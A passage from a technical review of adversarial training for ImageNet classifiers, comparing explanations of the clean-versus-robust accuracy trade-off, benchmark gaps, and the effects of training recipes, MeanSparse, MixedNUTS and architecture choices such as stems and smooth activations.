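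$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big],$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an image and 0.7 for a perturbed version within the budget. A model that gives exactly these values has no clean error, but the usual objective penalises it for changing its prediction. A model can lower its robust error by making its predictions more uniform across the neighbourhood, at the cost of accuracy.

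Pang and colleagues change the model's target from $p(y|x)$, the correct probabilities at the clean image, to $p(y|x')$, the correct probabilities at the perturbed image. They call the resulting error the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. The correct probabilities minimise both this error and the clean error, so by construction the two objectives no longer conflict.

Nobody can compute SCORE directly for photographs, because the correct probabilities are unknown. If a true distance $\mathcal{D}$ takes the place of KL, however, the usual robust error gives limits on it:

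$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}} \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} + C .$$

The constant $C$ is the expected largest change in the correct probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error helps until it reaches $C$, but lowering it further raises the minimum possible SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with $C$ at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise as the usual error fell below that value. For real images, Pang and colleagues replaced KL with squared error in existing methods. With a million generated training images, their models ranked at the top of the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

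The size of $C$ determines how much of the conflict on ImageNet this explains. A change of four levels out of 255 hardly alters what a person sees, so the correct probabilities should hardly change either, and $C$ should be close to zero for a clear photograph. If the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues believe, the usual objective and SCORE favour the same classifier. The definition matters more for ambiguous images. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also links robustness to uncertain labels, through the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs fit several classes. Even with a redefined training objective, researchers still score the finished models by robust accuracy, which counts any prediction other than the image's single label as a failure.

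### Non-robust features on unaltered images

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, non-robust features nearly always help on clean inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that these features hurt on some ImageNet photographs. They ran normally and adversarially trained versions of five architectures on the 50,000 unaltered validation images and recorded which version was right. For ResNet-50, with adversarial training at 4/255, both versions were right on 60.3% of the images and both were wrong on 20.2%. Only the normal version was right on 15.9%, and only the adversarially trained one on 3.6%. Across all 17 adversarially trained models, the share that only the robust model got right ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%, and the share that only the normal model got right ranged from 7.6% to 21.0%. The drop in clean accuracy is therefore a net effect, since adversarial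 training corrects some errors but introduces more.

They then tested whether fine detail was misleading the normal models, using the 2,140 images that a ResNet-50 trained under an ℓ2 budget classified correctly and the normal ResNet-50 did not. With the fine detail removed, the normal network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But it had gotten all of these images wrong to begin with, so any change to its predictions could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group and 873 others into it, which suggests that many of them lie near a decision boundary. Two normally trained networks would also disagree on some images, and without that comparison the 3.1% to 5.3% can't be attributed to non-robust features.

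Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which the weak features indicate the same class regardless of the reliable feature. They transplanted the fine detail of the misclassified images onto images that both networks classified correctly. The normal network gave the new image the donor's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The influence of fine detail on a real network therefore seems to depend on the rest of the image, although the label of a correctly classified image with strong evidence for its own class is hard to change.

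### Predictions about architecture

The explanations differ in whether the conflict would survive unlimited data, and in whether architecture should affect it.

| Explanation | Conflict with unlimited data | Differences between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Remains | None in the limit itself |
| Natural and boundary error | Depends on the distribution | Silent |
| Finite training data | Disappears | Expected, but not which design is better |
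| Network can't represent the robust classifier | Remains | Expected, in favour of more expressive designs |
| Definition of robust error | Remains where labels are uncertain | Silent |

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, so no architecture can exceed its bound. They also expect normal training to make all classifiers use the same weak features, which would let adversarial examples transfer between any two of them. But Su and colleagues found that most adversarial images transferred well only within an architecture family, so real networks seem to use partly different non-robust features depending on their design. The *Natural Jammers* results also support this, but less clearly. The groups of images that only the robust model got right overlapped by 40% to 47% within an architecture and usually by less than 15% between architectures. But the comparisons within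 an architecture shared the same normal model, which raises their overlap for reasons unrelated to design.

The class-separation argument also gives no information about architecture, because it only establishes that a suitable classifier exists. Yang and colleagues suggest that designers have tuned their networks for clean accuracy and that searching for other designs could improve both measures. The finite-data explanation gives a reason to expect this. When many functions fit the training images, the architecture helps determine which one training finds, just as the bias toward short weight vectors did in the linear example. An architecture biased toward functions that suit natural images should lose less clean accuracy under adversarial training, and the differences between architectures should shrink as the training set grows.

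Another explanation, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to Nakkiran (2019), is that a network may be too simple to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. If so, larger or more expressive networks should show less conflict between the two. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because deep networks can fit even randomly labelled training images. But fitting a set of images is easier than keeping the right label throughout the neighbourhood of each one, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on test data show that ordinary designs can do this only for small images in ten classes.

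## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

The theories don't settle how much clean accuracy an ImageNet model must lose to be robust. Researchers can measure how much existing models lose, but the result depends on which normally trained model they use for comparison. Papers on adversarial training usually report the new model's clean and robust accuracy without this comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides it for the models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended models.

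### The choice of reference model

Thirty of the models in Bunzel's collection are ImageNet classifiers tested at 4/255. For each one he calculated the clean-accuracy gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r,$$

where $a_m$ is the clean accuracy of the robust model $m$ and $r$ is that of a normally trained reference. A robust model with 75% clean accuracy has a gap of −8 points to a reference with 83%. On average, the 30 models have 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

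Most of Bunzel's references come from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results with 105 entries for normal ImageNet models. For the same-architecture comparison, he looked up each architecture in the torchvision library or in the paper that introduced it.

| Reference | Clean accuracy of the reference | Mean gap (points) | Most favourable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 91.0% | −17.9 | −9.5 |
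| Best entry up to the robust model's year | 91.0% (median) | −17.8 | −9.5 |
| Median of the ten best entries | 89.9% | −16.7 | −8.4 |
| Median of all entries | 82.6% | −9.5 | −1.1 |
| Same architecture | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 | +0.4 |

The −17.9-point gap to the best entry reflects every difference between the two models, such as size, design and training data. It shrinks by more than half when the reference model has the same architecture, so it is a poor estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy.

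The best entry is CoCa, a 2022 model from Google, at 91.0%. Bunzel also calculated the references without entries that used extra training data, but the best accuracy and the median of the top ten stayed the same. CoCa should have been excluded, because Google trained it on about three billion labelled images and a large set of captioned web images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Bunzel excluded models using a label in Papers with Code, which he warns may be unreliable. By his count, 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. A fairer reference for them is a ViT-L that Liu and colleagues tested, which first learned to reconstruct masked ImageNet images and reached 85.1%. The mean gap to that model is about 12 points.

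The same-architecture reference has a different problem, because torchvision offers two sets of weights for some architectures. Bunzel chose the older set, trained with the originally published recipe. For ResNet-50, the older weights reach 76% accuracy and the newer ones about 81%, so the choice changes the gap by about five points. The older weights are the better reference for a robust ResNet-50 that also had a short, simple training schedule, because the adversarial examples are then the main difference between the two models. Someone choosing a model to deploy could use the newer weights, so they should measure the loss against those.

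One robust model exceeds its same-architecture reference by 0.4 points, which suggests a weak reference more than a benefit of adversarial training. Bunzel also counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, although he paired some modified designs with the nearest standard one.

### The same architectures trained both ways

ARES-Bench allows a closer comparison, because Liu and colleagues tested 11 architectures in both a version trained normally on ImageNet-1k and one that they trained adversarially at 4/255. They measured clean accuracy on the full validation set. The mean gap across the 11 is −6.8 points. These are seven of them:

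| Architecture | Normal training | Adversarial training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | −9.8 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 70.1% | −11.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | −5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | −6.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | −6.6 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | −2.4 |

ViT-B seems to lose very little accuracy because its normal version is weak. With self-supervised pre-training, the same architecture reaches 83.6% in ARES-Bench, 10.2 points above the adversarially trained model. The gap also depends on the adversarial training recipe. ARES-Bench includes two additional robust ResNet-50 models from other groups, with clean accuracies of 64.2% and 62.9%, so the gap for this architecture ranges from −9.8 to −13.0 points. Overall, adversarial training at 4/255 has typically lowered an ImageNet model's clean accuracy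 by roughly 6 to 10 points, though the choice of normal and adversarial training recipes can shift the figure by several points.

The average clean accuracy of robust models in Bunzel's collection rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. Much of this gain probably came from better base architectures rather than from losing less accuracy to adversarial training. In the table, the robust ConvNeXt-L is 12.0 points more accurate than the robust ResNet-50, but their normal versions already differ by 8.4 points, so the smaller loss accounts for only 3.6.

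### The frontier among robust models

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust classifiers with human judgments in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. To do so, they collected the clean and robust accuracy of 21 robust models on the same 1,000 validation images. Liu and colleagues trained four of the models, and the other 17 were among the 24 most robust ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025.

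The 17 come from groups that changed different things. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman et al., 2020) applied ordinary adversarial training to standard networks, including a Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels than a ResNet-50. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti et al., 2022) developed a training recipe for XCiT transformers. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) also changed the recipe for transformers, but trained for only ten epochs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh et al., 2023) replaced the first layer of ConvNeXt and ViT with a few small convolutions (a convolutional stem) and revised the training scheme. *MIMIR* (Xu et al., 2024) added a pre-training stage with masked images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz et al., 2024) penalised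 large gradients with respect to the input image.

| Model | Trained by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Liu, 2023 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L | Rodríguez-Muñoz, 2024 | 79.6% | 55.5% |
| Swin-B | Rodríguez-Muñoz, 2024 | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Swin-L | Xu, 2024 | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu, 2023 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | Singh, 2023 | 78.1% | 60.5% |
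| Swin-B | Xu, 2024 | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| XCiT-L | Debenedetti, 2022 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Swin-B | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, 2022 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Salman, 2020 | 70.5% | 40.0% |

Liu and colleagues' Swin-L has the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy of all 21 models, so it dominates the other 20 and is the only model on the Pareto frontier. Their ConvNeXt-L dominates 15 of the others. The rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy across the 21 models is 0.79. Among these models, then, better training and better architectures have mostly raised both accuracies.

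Small changes to the test could, however, add models to this frontier of one. The model on it, a Swin-L, leads in clean accuracy by 0.1 points, or one image out of 1,000. If the sample had contained two more images that only Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin-L gets right, that model would have joined the frontier. A different attack also changes the result. Under 100 steps of PGD instead of AutoAttack, Xu and colleagues' Swin-L scores 64.4% and Liu and colleagues' 63.9%, so both are on the frontier.

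The frontier would also be longer if the collection included normally trained models. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has 86.6% clean accuracy and would be on any frontier with these 21 models, although an attack at 4/255 would fool it on nearly every image. Users can choose such models too, so they still face a trade-off between the best robust models and the best normally trained ones, and the collection has no models in that range.

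### MeanSparse and the RobustBench sample

RobustBench uses a different, larger sample of 5,000 validation images, and its scores differ from those above. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 59.6% on RobustBench and 62.3% on the smaller sample. The standard errors are about 0.7 and 1.5 points, so chance can explain most of the gap. But the gap is larger than many of the differences between leading models, so comparing scores across the two samples is unreliable.

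The most robust of the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel took from RobustBench is a modified version of this Swin-L. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, change a network after its adversarial training is complete. Before each activation function they insert an operator that works on each channel separately:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

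Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the training images, and α sets the width of the band that the operator flattens. Amini and colleagues reason that small deviations from the mean are common and so carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can still add up many of them. The method needs no further training, only one pass through the training images to calculate μ and σ, which took 89 minutes for a ConvNeXt-L.

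On the RobustBench sample, the operator raised Swin-L's robust accuracy from 59.6% to 62.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.92% to 78.86% according to Amini and colleagues, or to 78.80% in Bunzel's data. The modified version therefore does not dominate the original Swin-L, but only because the original correctly classifies three to six more of the 5,000 clean images.

The size of the robust gain is less certain, because within the band the operator masks gradients the way Goodfellow's staircase does. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two more tests on a small CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.2. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the operator raised robust accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an attack that avoids changing the features the operator would flatten. It lowered the modified network's accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the original network's 51.6%.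 These results suggest part of the gain is real. But none of their experiments computes the gradient as if the operator were absent, the correction that defeats the staircase, and they did not repeat the two tests on ImageNet.

MeanSparse also can't replace adversarial training. It raised a normally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 49.1% to 52.1% at a perturbation size of 1/255, but at 4/255 the network still misclassified nearly every image.

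### How better training moved the frontier

Between Salman and colleagues' Wide ResNet-50 and Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, the frontier on the sample of 1,000 images moved outward by 9.2 points of clean accuracy and 22.3 points of robust accuracy. Both the architecture and the training changed, so comparing these two models doesn't separate their effects. Swin-B gives a better idea of the effect of training, because four groups trained it and results for all four versions are available on the same images. The version from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* scores 75.3% clean and 38.8% robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues' version scores 76.6% and 57.3%, and Xu and colleagues' scores 77.6% and 57.7%. Changing the training recipe on the same architecture therefore added more than 18 points of robust accuracy and also improved clean accuracy.

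Liu and colleagues examined parts of their recipe one at a time on Swin-S, a smaller Swin. They began with plain adversarial training and added standard techniques against overfitting:

- RandAugment, which applies random changes such as shearing or higher contrast to the training images
- Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels
- label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others
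- weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training

| Training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| with RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| with RandAugment and Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| with RandAugment, Mixup and label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| with all four techniques | 76.6% | 55.6% |

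Together the four techniques added 2.7 points to clean accuracy and 6.9 points to robust accuracy without changing the network or the training images. Mixup contributed the most to both, which fits the finite-data explanation of the conflict because Mixup in effect gives the network more varied examples. The last step, weight averaging, changed the results by only two or three images out of 1,000, too few to tell whether it helps. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, didn't help, and at its strongest setting it lowered robust accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%.

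Longer training probably accounts for much of the rest. The Swin-B in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* had ten epochs of adversarial training, whereas Reznik and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues trained their Swin-L for 300. Even the Swin-S without any of the four techniques was ten points more robust than that Swin-B. Short training also seems to hurt a plain ViT more than a Swin. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reports robust accuracy of 28.8% for a ViT-B and 37.9% for a Swin-B after ten epochs. Its improved recipe raised the ViT-B's robust accuracy to 34.6% and its clean accuracy by nearly seven points, but raised the Swin-B's robust accuracy by less than a point.

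Pre-training on other data, without adversarial examples, either raised accuracy slightly or lowered it. A Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of robust accuracy over one trained from scratch. The main benefit was speed, as the pre-trained network was about as robust after 100 epochs as the other was at the end of training. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP's image network lowered clean accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0% and robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

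### Adversarial training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used adversarial examples throughout training and increased both the amount of data and the size of the network. They trained their largest model, a ViT-g with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The largest earlier robust ImageNet networks had about 200 million parameters. Because web images have captions instead of class labels, the network learns to match images with captions, as CLIP does, and the attacker tries to break the match. A text network taken from a CLIP-style model turns the captions into vectors and stays fixed during training.

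Ordinary adversarial training on this scale would be too expensive, so Wang and colleagues split it into two stages in a method they call AdvXL:

1. A long pre-training stage uses small images, 112 pixels wide by default, and an attack with a single gradient step.
2. A short fine-tuning stage uses images 224 pixels wide and a three-step attack.

A ViT-B adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k with full-size images throughout reached 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Pre-training on smaller images and then fine-tuning took about a quarter of the computation and gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Without fine-tuning, the network pre-trained on smaller images reached only 68.5% and 39.3%.

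For a network of fixed size, the adversarial training method that uses less computation is worse on both clean accuracy and robustness. But for a fixed amount of computation, developers can use what it saves to train a larger network on more images, and the result can be better on both. Whether a technique moves the Pareto frontier outward can depend on whether one holds network size or computation constant.

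The ViT-g reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench's selection of 5,000 images, 11.4 points above the previous best. Wang and colleagues' code repository lists its clean accuracy as 83.9%. Both figures are higher than those of any of the 30 models in Bunzel's ImageNet collection, so the ViT-g would dominate them all if it were included. Its training used only ℓ∞ perturbations, but it also improved on earlier ℓ∞-trained models under two other norms. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, about 14 points above the best of those models.

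A robust model can be more accurate than many normal ones, since 83.9% is above the Papers with Code median of 82.6%. It is still 7.1 points below CoCa, which also learned from billions of images. That gap is close to the average loss of 6.8 points in ARES-Bench, where both versions of each architecture were trained on far less data. If robust models lost clean accuracy only because they had too few images, the gap should be much smaller at this scale. The comparison is only suggestive, because CoCa differs in architecture, data and training objective. The proper reference would be a ViT-g trained normally on the same data.

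The result also can't be credited to data alone, because the network was about five times as large as its predecessors and the last part of its fine-tuning used images 336 pixels wide instead of the usual 224. Most groups could not repeat the experiment, so for them the models trained only on ImageNet form the more realistic frontier.

### Settings that trade one accuracy for the other

Some settings mainly trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, moving a model along a frontier. A paper that reports only the accuracy that improved can make this trade look like progress. To distinguish a trade from progress, one can adjust the old method's setting until its clean accuracy matches the new method's, then compare their robust accuracies.

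Training with a larger perturbation budget, ε, forces the network to keep the same label over a larger neighbourhood of each image. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, it also makes more of the weak features useless. ARES-Bench has one ImageNet comparison, between the two robust versions of ResNet-152 whose curves cross. The version trained at 4/255 has 72.4% clean accuracy. The one trained against larger perturbations, which is more robust only at the larger attack budget, has 65.4%. The two versions also differ in design and recipe, so the training budget doesn't account for all of the seven-point difference. Still, developers who train for a stronger attack than they will face can expect to lose clean accuracy for protection they don't use.

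**The number of attack steps.** More steps find worse perturbations within the same budget, which makes the training harder. Wang and colleagues varied the steps in each stage of AdvXL for the ViT-B:

| Stage | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
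| Pre-training | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Pre-training | 2 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| Pre-training | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

In fine-tuning, going from one step to three lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.9 points, so the model moves along a frontier. In pre-training, the same change lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points without improving robust accuracy. Pre-training with three steps therefore gives a dominated model and takes twice as much computation.

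On CIFAR-10, varying the weight in TRADES produced models with different trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used TRADES for their ImageNet models. Both groups minimised the loss on perturbed images alone, so their models have no such weight to adjust. The trade-off rates from CIFAR-10 should not be applied to these models either, since that experiment had ten classes, much smaller images and twice the attack budget.

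The MeanSparse operator needs no training, so Amini and colleagues could vary α, which sets the width of its band, on an already trained network. This table reports robust accuracy under APGD-CE, the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| α | ConvNeXt-L, clean | ConvNeXt-L, robust | RaWideResNet, clean | RaWideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 78.02% | 60.28% | 73.58% | 52.24% |
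| 0.20 | 78.04% | 60.88% | 73.28% | 53.78% |
| 0.25 | 77.94% | 61.12% | 72.82% | 53.92% |
| 0.35 | 77.74% | 61.54% | 71.74% | 52.92% |
| 0.50 | 76.90% | 62.32% | 61.78% | 43.06% |

For ConvNeXt-L, a narrow band at α = 0.20 improves robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, so the modified network dominates the original. Wider bands add about 1.3 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. RaWideResNet, a convolutional network designed for robustness, tolerates much less widening. Beyond α = 0.25, its clean and robust accuracy both fall because the operator starts to remove information that the network needs. Finding the best setting therefore requires testing each network. If those tests use the same images as the final evaluation, the reported gain will be slightly too high.

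**Mixing two classifiers.** The simplest mixture picks one of two models at random for each image. Suppose it uses Liu and colleagues' robust Swin-L three times out of four and otherwise a normally trained Swin-L, with clean accuracies of 78.7% and 86.3%. The mixture's clean accuracy is

$$0.75\times 78.7 + 0.25\times 86.3 = 80.6\%.$$

If the normal model fails on every attacked image and the robust one stays at 62.3%, the mixture's robust accuracy is 0.75 × 62.3, or 46.7%. The mixture then gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 15.6 points of robust accuracy, a far worse trade-off than in the other settings.

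Bai and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, get around this by combining the two models' output probabilities for every image. Let $w$ be the weight of the robust model and $1-w$ that of the normal one. An attacker may control the normal model completely and make it give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture still answers correctly if the robust model's probability for the correct class exceeds that for every other class by more than

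$$\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

With $w = 0.6$, the required lead is 0.67. If the robust model under attack gives the correct class 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, its lead is 0.85 and the mixture remains correct. If the robust model is unsure about an unaltered image and prefers the wrong class by 0.40 to 0.35, a confident normal model can correct the error. The method depends on the robust model being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues increase that difference by transforming the robust model's logits before mixing, without retraining either network.

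MixedNUTS probably has the highest clean accuracy of the 30 ImageNet models in VanillaBench, at 81.5%. Bunzel credits that figure to Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, but Reznik and colleagues measured only 77.1% for that model, and a difference of more than four points is too large for sampling error. MixedNUTS is on the leaderboard, and Bunzel names it as the model with the smallest gap on CIFAR-10. If 81.5% is its score, it belongs on the frontier of the 30 models with the MeanSparse Swin-L. It lies in the otherwise empty region between robust and normal models, but it requires running two large networks on every image.

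## Which parts of an architecture affect the trade-off

The robust Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L differ from a robust ResNet-50 in many parts at once, so comparing their scores can't show which parts matter. Researchers therefore run ablations, in which they change one component, train both versions with the same recipe and compare the results. A change that raises both clean and robust accuracy moves the frontier outward.

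These experiments take a lot of compute on ImageNet because every variant needs its own adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used about 20,000 GPU hours. Many earlier ablations therefore covered only CIFAR-10, and some of their conclusions do not hold on ImageNet. Unless stated otherwise, figures are for ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

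### The input stem

The stem, the first stage of a network, turns the image into a smaller grid of feature vectors. A patch stem cuts the image into squares that don't overlap and applies one linear map to each. The squares are 16 pixels wide in ViT and 4 in ConvNeXt. A convolutional stem shrinks the image in several steps with small, overlapping filters. Singh and colleagues used four convolutional layers for ViT-S and two for ConvNeXt-T, each followed by layer normalisation and a smooth activation function. The new stem increases the number of parameters by 3.3% in ViT-S and 0.1% in ConvNeXt-T.

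Xiao and colleagues had found that a convolutional stem makes normal training of ViTs more stable. Adversarial training is harder to optimise, so Singh and colleagues thought it might benefit too. They tested ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T and an intermediate design called Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has ViT's layout of identical blocks at a single resolution but uses convolutions instead of attention. The basic recipe was 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. The full recipe started from a normally trained network and used strong augmentation for 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, including attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 2, which training did not include.

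| Architecture and recipe | Stem | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, basic | Patch | 61.5% | 31.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-S, basic | Convolutional | 62.8% | 34.4% | 39.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, basic | Patch | 60.5% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, basic | Convolutional | 62.1% | 33.5% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, basic | Patch | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, basic | Convolutional | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
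| ViT-S, full | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| ViT-S, full | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, full | Patch | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, full | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, full | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, full | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

In all six pairs, the convolutional stem dominates the patch stem. The ℓ∞ gain is clear for ViT-S, but for ConvNeXt-T it is at most 0.9 points, or 45 of the 5,000 test images. Larger networks showed a similar pattern after 50 epochs. ViT-B gained 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of robust accuracy, while ConvNeXt-B hardly changed. ConvNeXt may benefit less because its patches are already small.

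The gains against ℓ2 attacks are much larger. Singh and colleagues call their cause an open question, but filter size seems to matter. When they shrank the first filter of ConvNeXt-T's new stem from 7×7 to 5×5 and then to 3×3, ℓ2 robust accuracy rose from 38.8% to 44.2% and then 47.8%, while ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell slightly, from 47.6% to 47.4% and then 46.2%. These stems began adversarial training with random weights. When the networks with 5×5 and 3×3 filters went through normal training first, the difference between them was negligible.

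A convolutional stem also adds activation and normalisation layers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of overlap. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating it by changing the stem of ResNet-50 gradually. The models were trained with a fast form of adversarial training, and robust accuracy was measured with ten-step PGD. With non-overlapping 4×4 patches, robust accuracy was 31.7%. Reducing the stride from four pixels to three, two and one raised it to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 55.4% to 56.7%. Overlap therefore seems to help, although a smaller stride also gives the next layers a finer grid.

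With its original stem, a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer that each halve the resolution, ResNet-50 reached 56.1% clean and 30.6% robust accuracy. Delaying the second halving until the network's first block raised these to 57.1% and 33.1%. Widening the original stem from 64 to 96 channels raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.5, with only 10,000 extra parameters.

Unlike the studies of normally trained models, Singh and colleagues also isolated the effect of resolution by varying the size of the test images without retraining. Larger images helped only up to a point, and less against a stronger attacker. For ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, going from 224 to 256 pixels raised clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though the attacker could change more values. At 320 pixels and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was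 2.5 points lower than at 224 pixels.

### Smooth activation functions

An activation function acts on every number that passes from one layer to the next. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Smooth alternatives have a slope that changes gradually. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, and GELU has a similar shape. Parametric Softplus follows ReLU closely:

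$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}} .$$

The slope matters more in adversarial training because training uses gradients both with respect to the image, to generate the attack, and with respect to the weights, to update the network. A single-step attack like FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting image to predict the loss some distance away.

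At an input of −0.1, a ReLU has a slope of 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the perturbation is about to push its input above zero. Parametric Softplus with α = 10 has a slope of 0.27 at the same point, so the gradient reflects part of the effect of that push. At +0.1, the slope is 1 for ReLU and 0.73 for Parametric Softplus.

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) separated the two uses of the gradient, generating attacks and updating weights. Their ResNet-50 always computed its outputs with ReLU, but they replaced ReLU's slope with that of Parametric Softplus when computing one or both gradients. They trained with a single-step attack and tested with 200-step PGD.

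| Gradients computed with the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Training attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Smoothing ReLU's gradient only when computing the training attack raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy, as stronger training attacks often do. Xie and colleagues confirmed that smoothing strengthens the attack. A single-step attack reduced a normally trained ResNet-50 to 16.9% accuracy with ReLU's own gradient and to 12.9% with the smoothed one. Smoothing the gradient used for weight updates helped more, improving both clean accuracy and robustness, so stronger attacks explain the smaller part of the benefit in this experiment.

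Extra training computation did not make the ReLU network much more robust. Adding a second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8 points while raising clean accuracy by 2.6.

Using a smooth function for the outputs as well brought larger gains. Robust accuracy rose to 38.7% with Parametric Softplus and to 42.3% with SiLU, whose clean accuracy was 69.7%. Unlike ReLU, these functions also give non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To rule that out as the cause, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and robust accuracy still reached 40.3%.

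A further test used ELU, which has an adjustable parameter α and is smooth only at α = 1. Raising α to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points. With CELU, a variant that is smooth at every α, the same change lowered it by only 0.5 points. This is good evidence that smoothness itself affects robustness.

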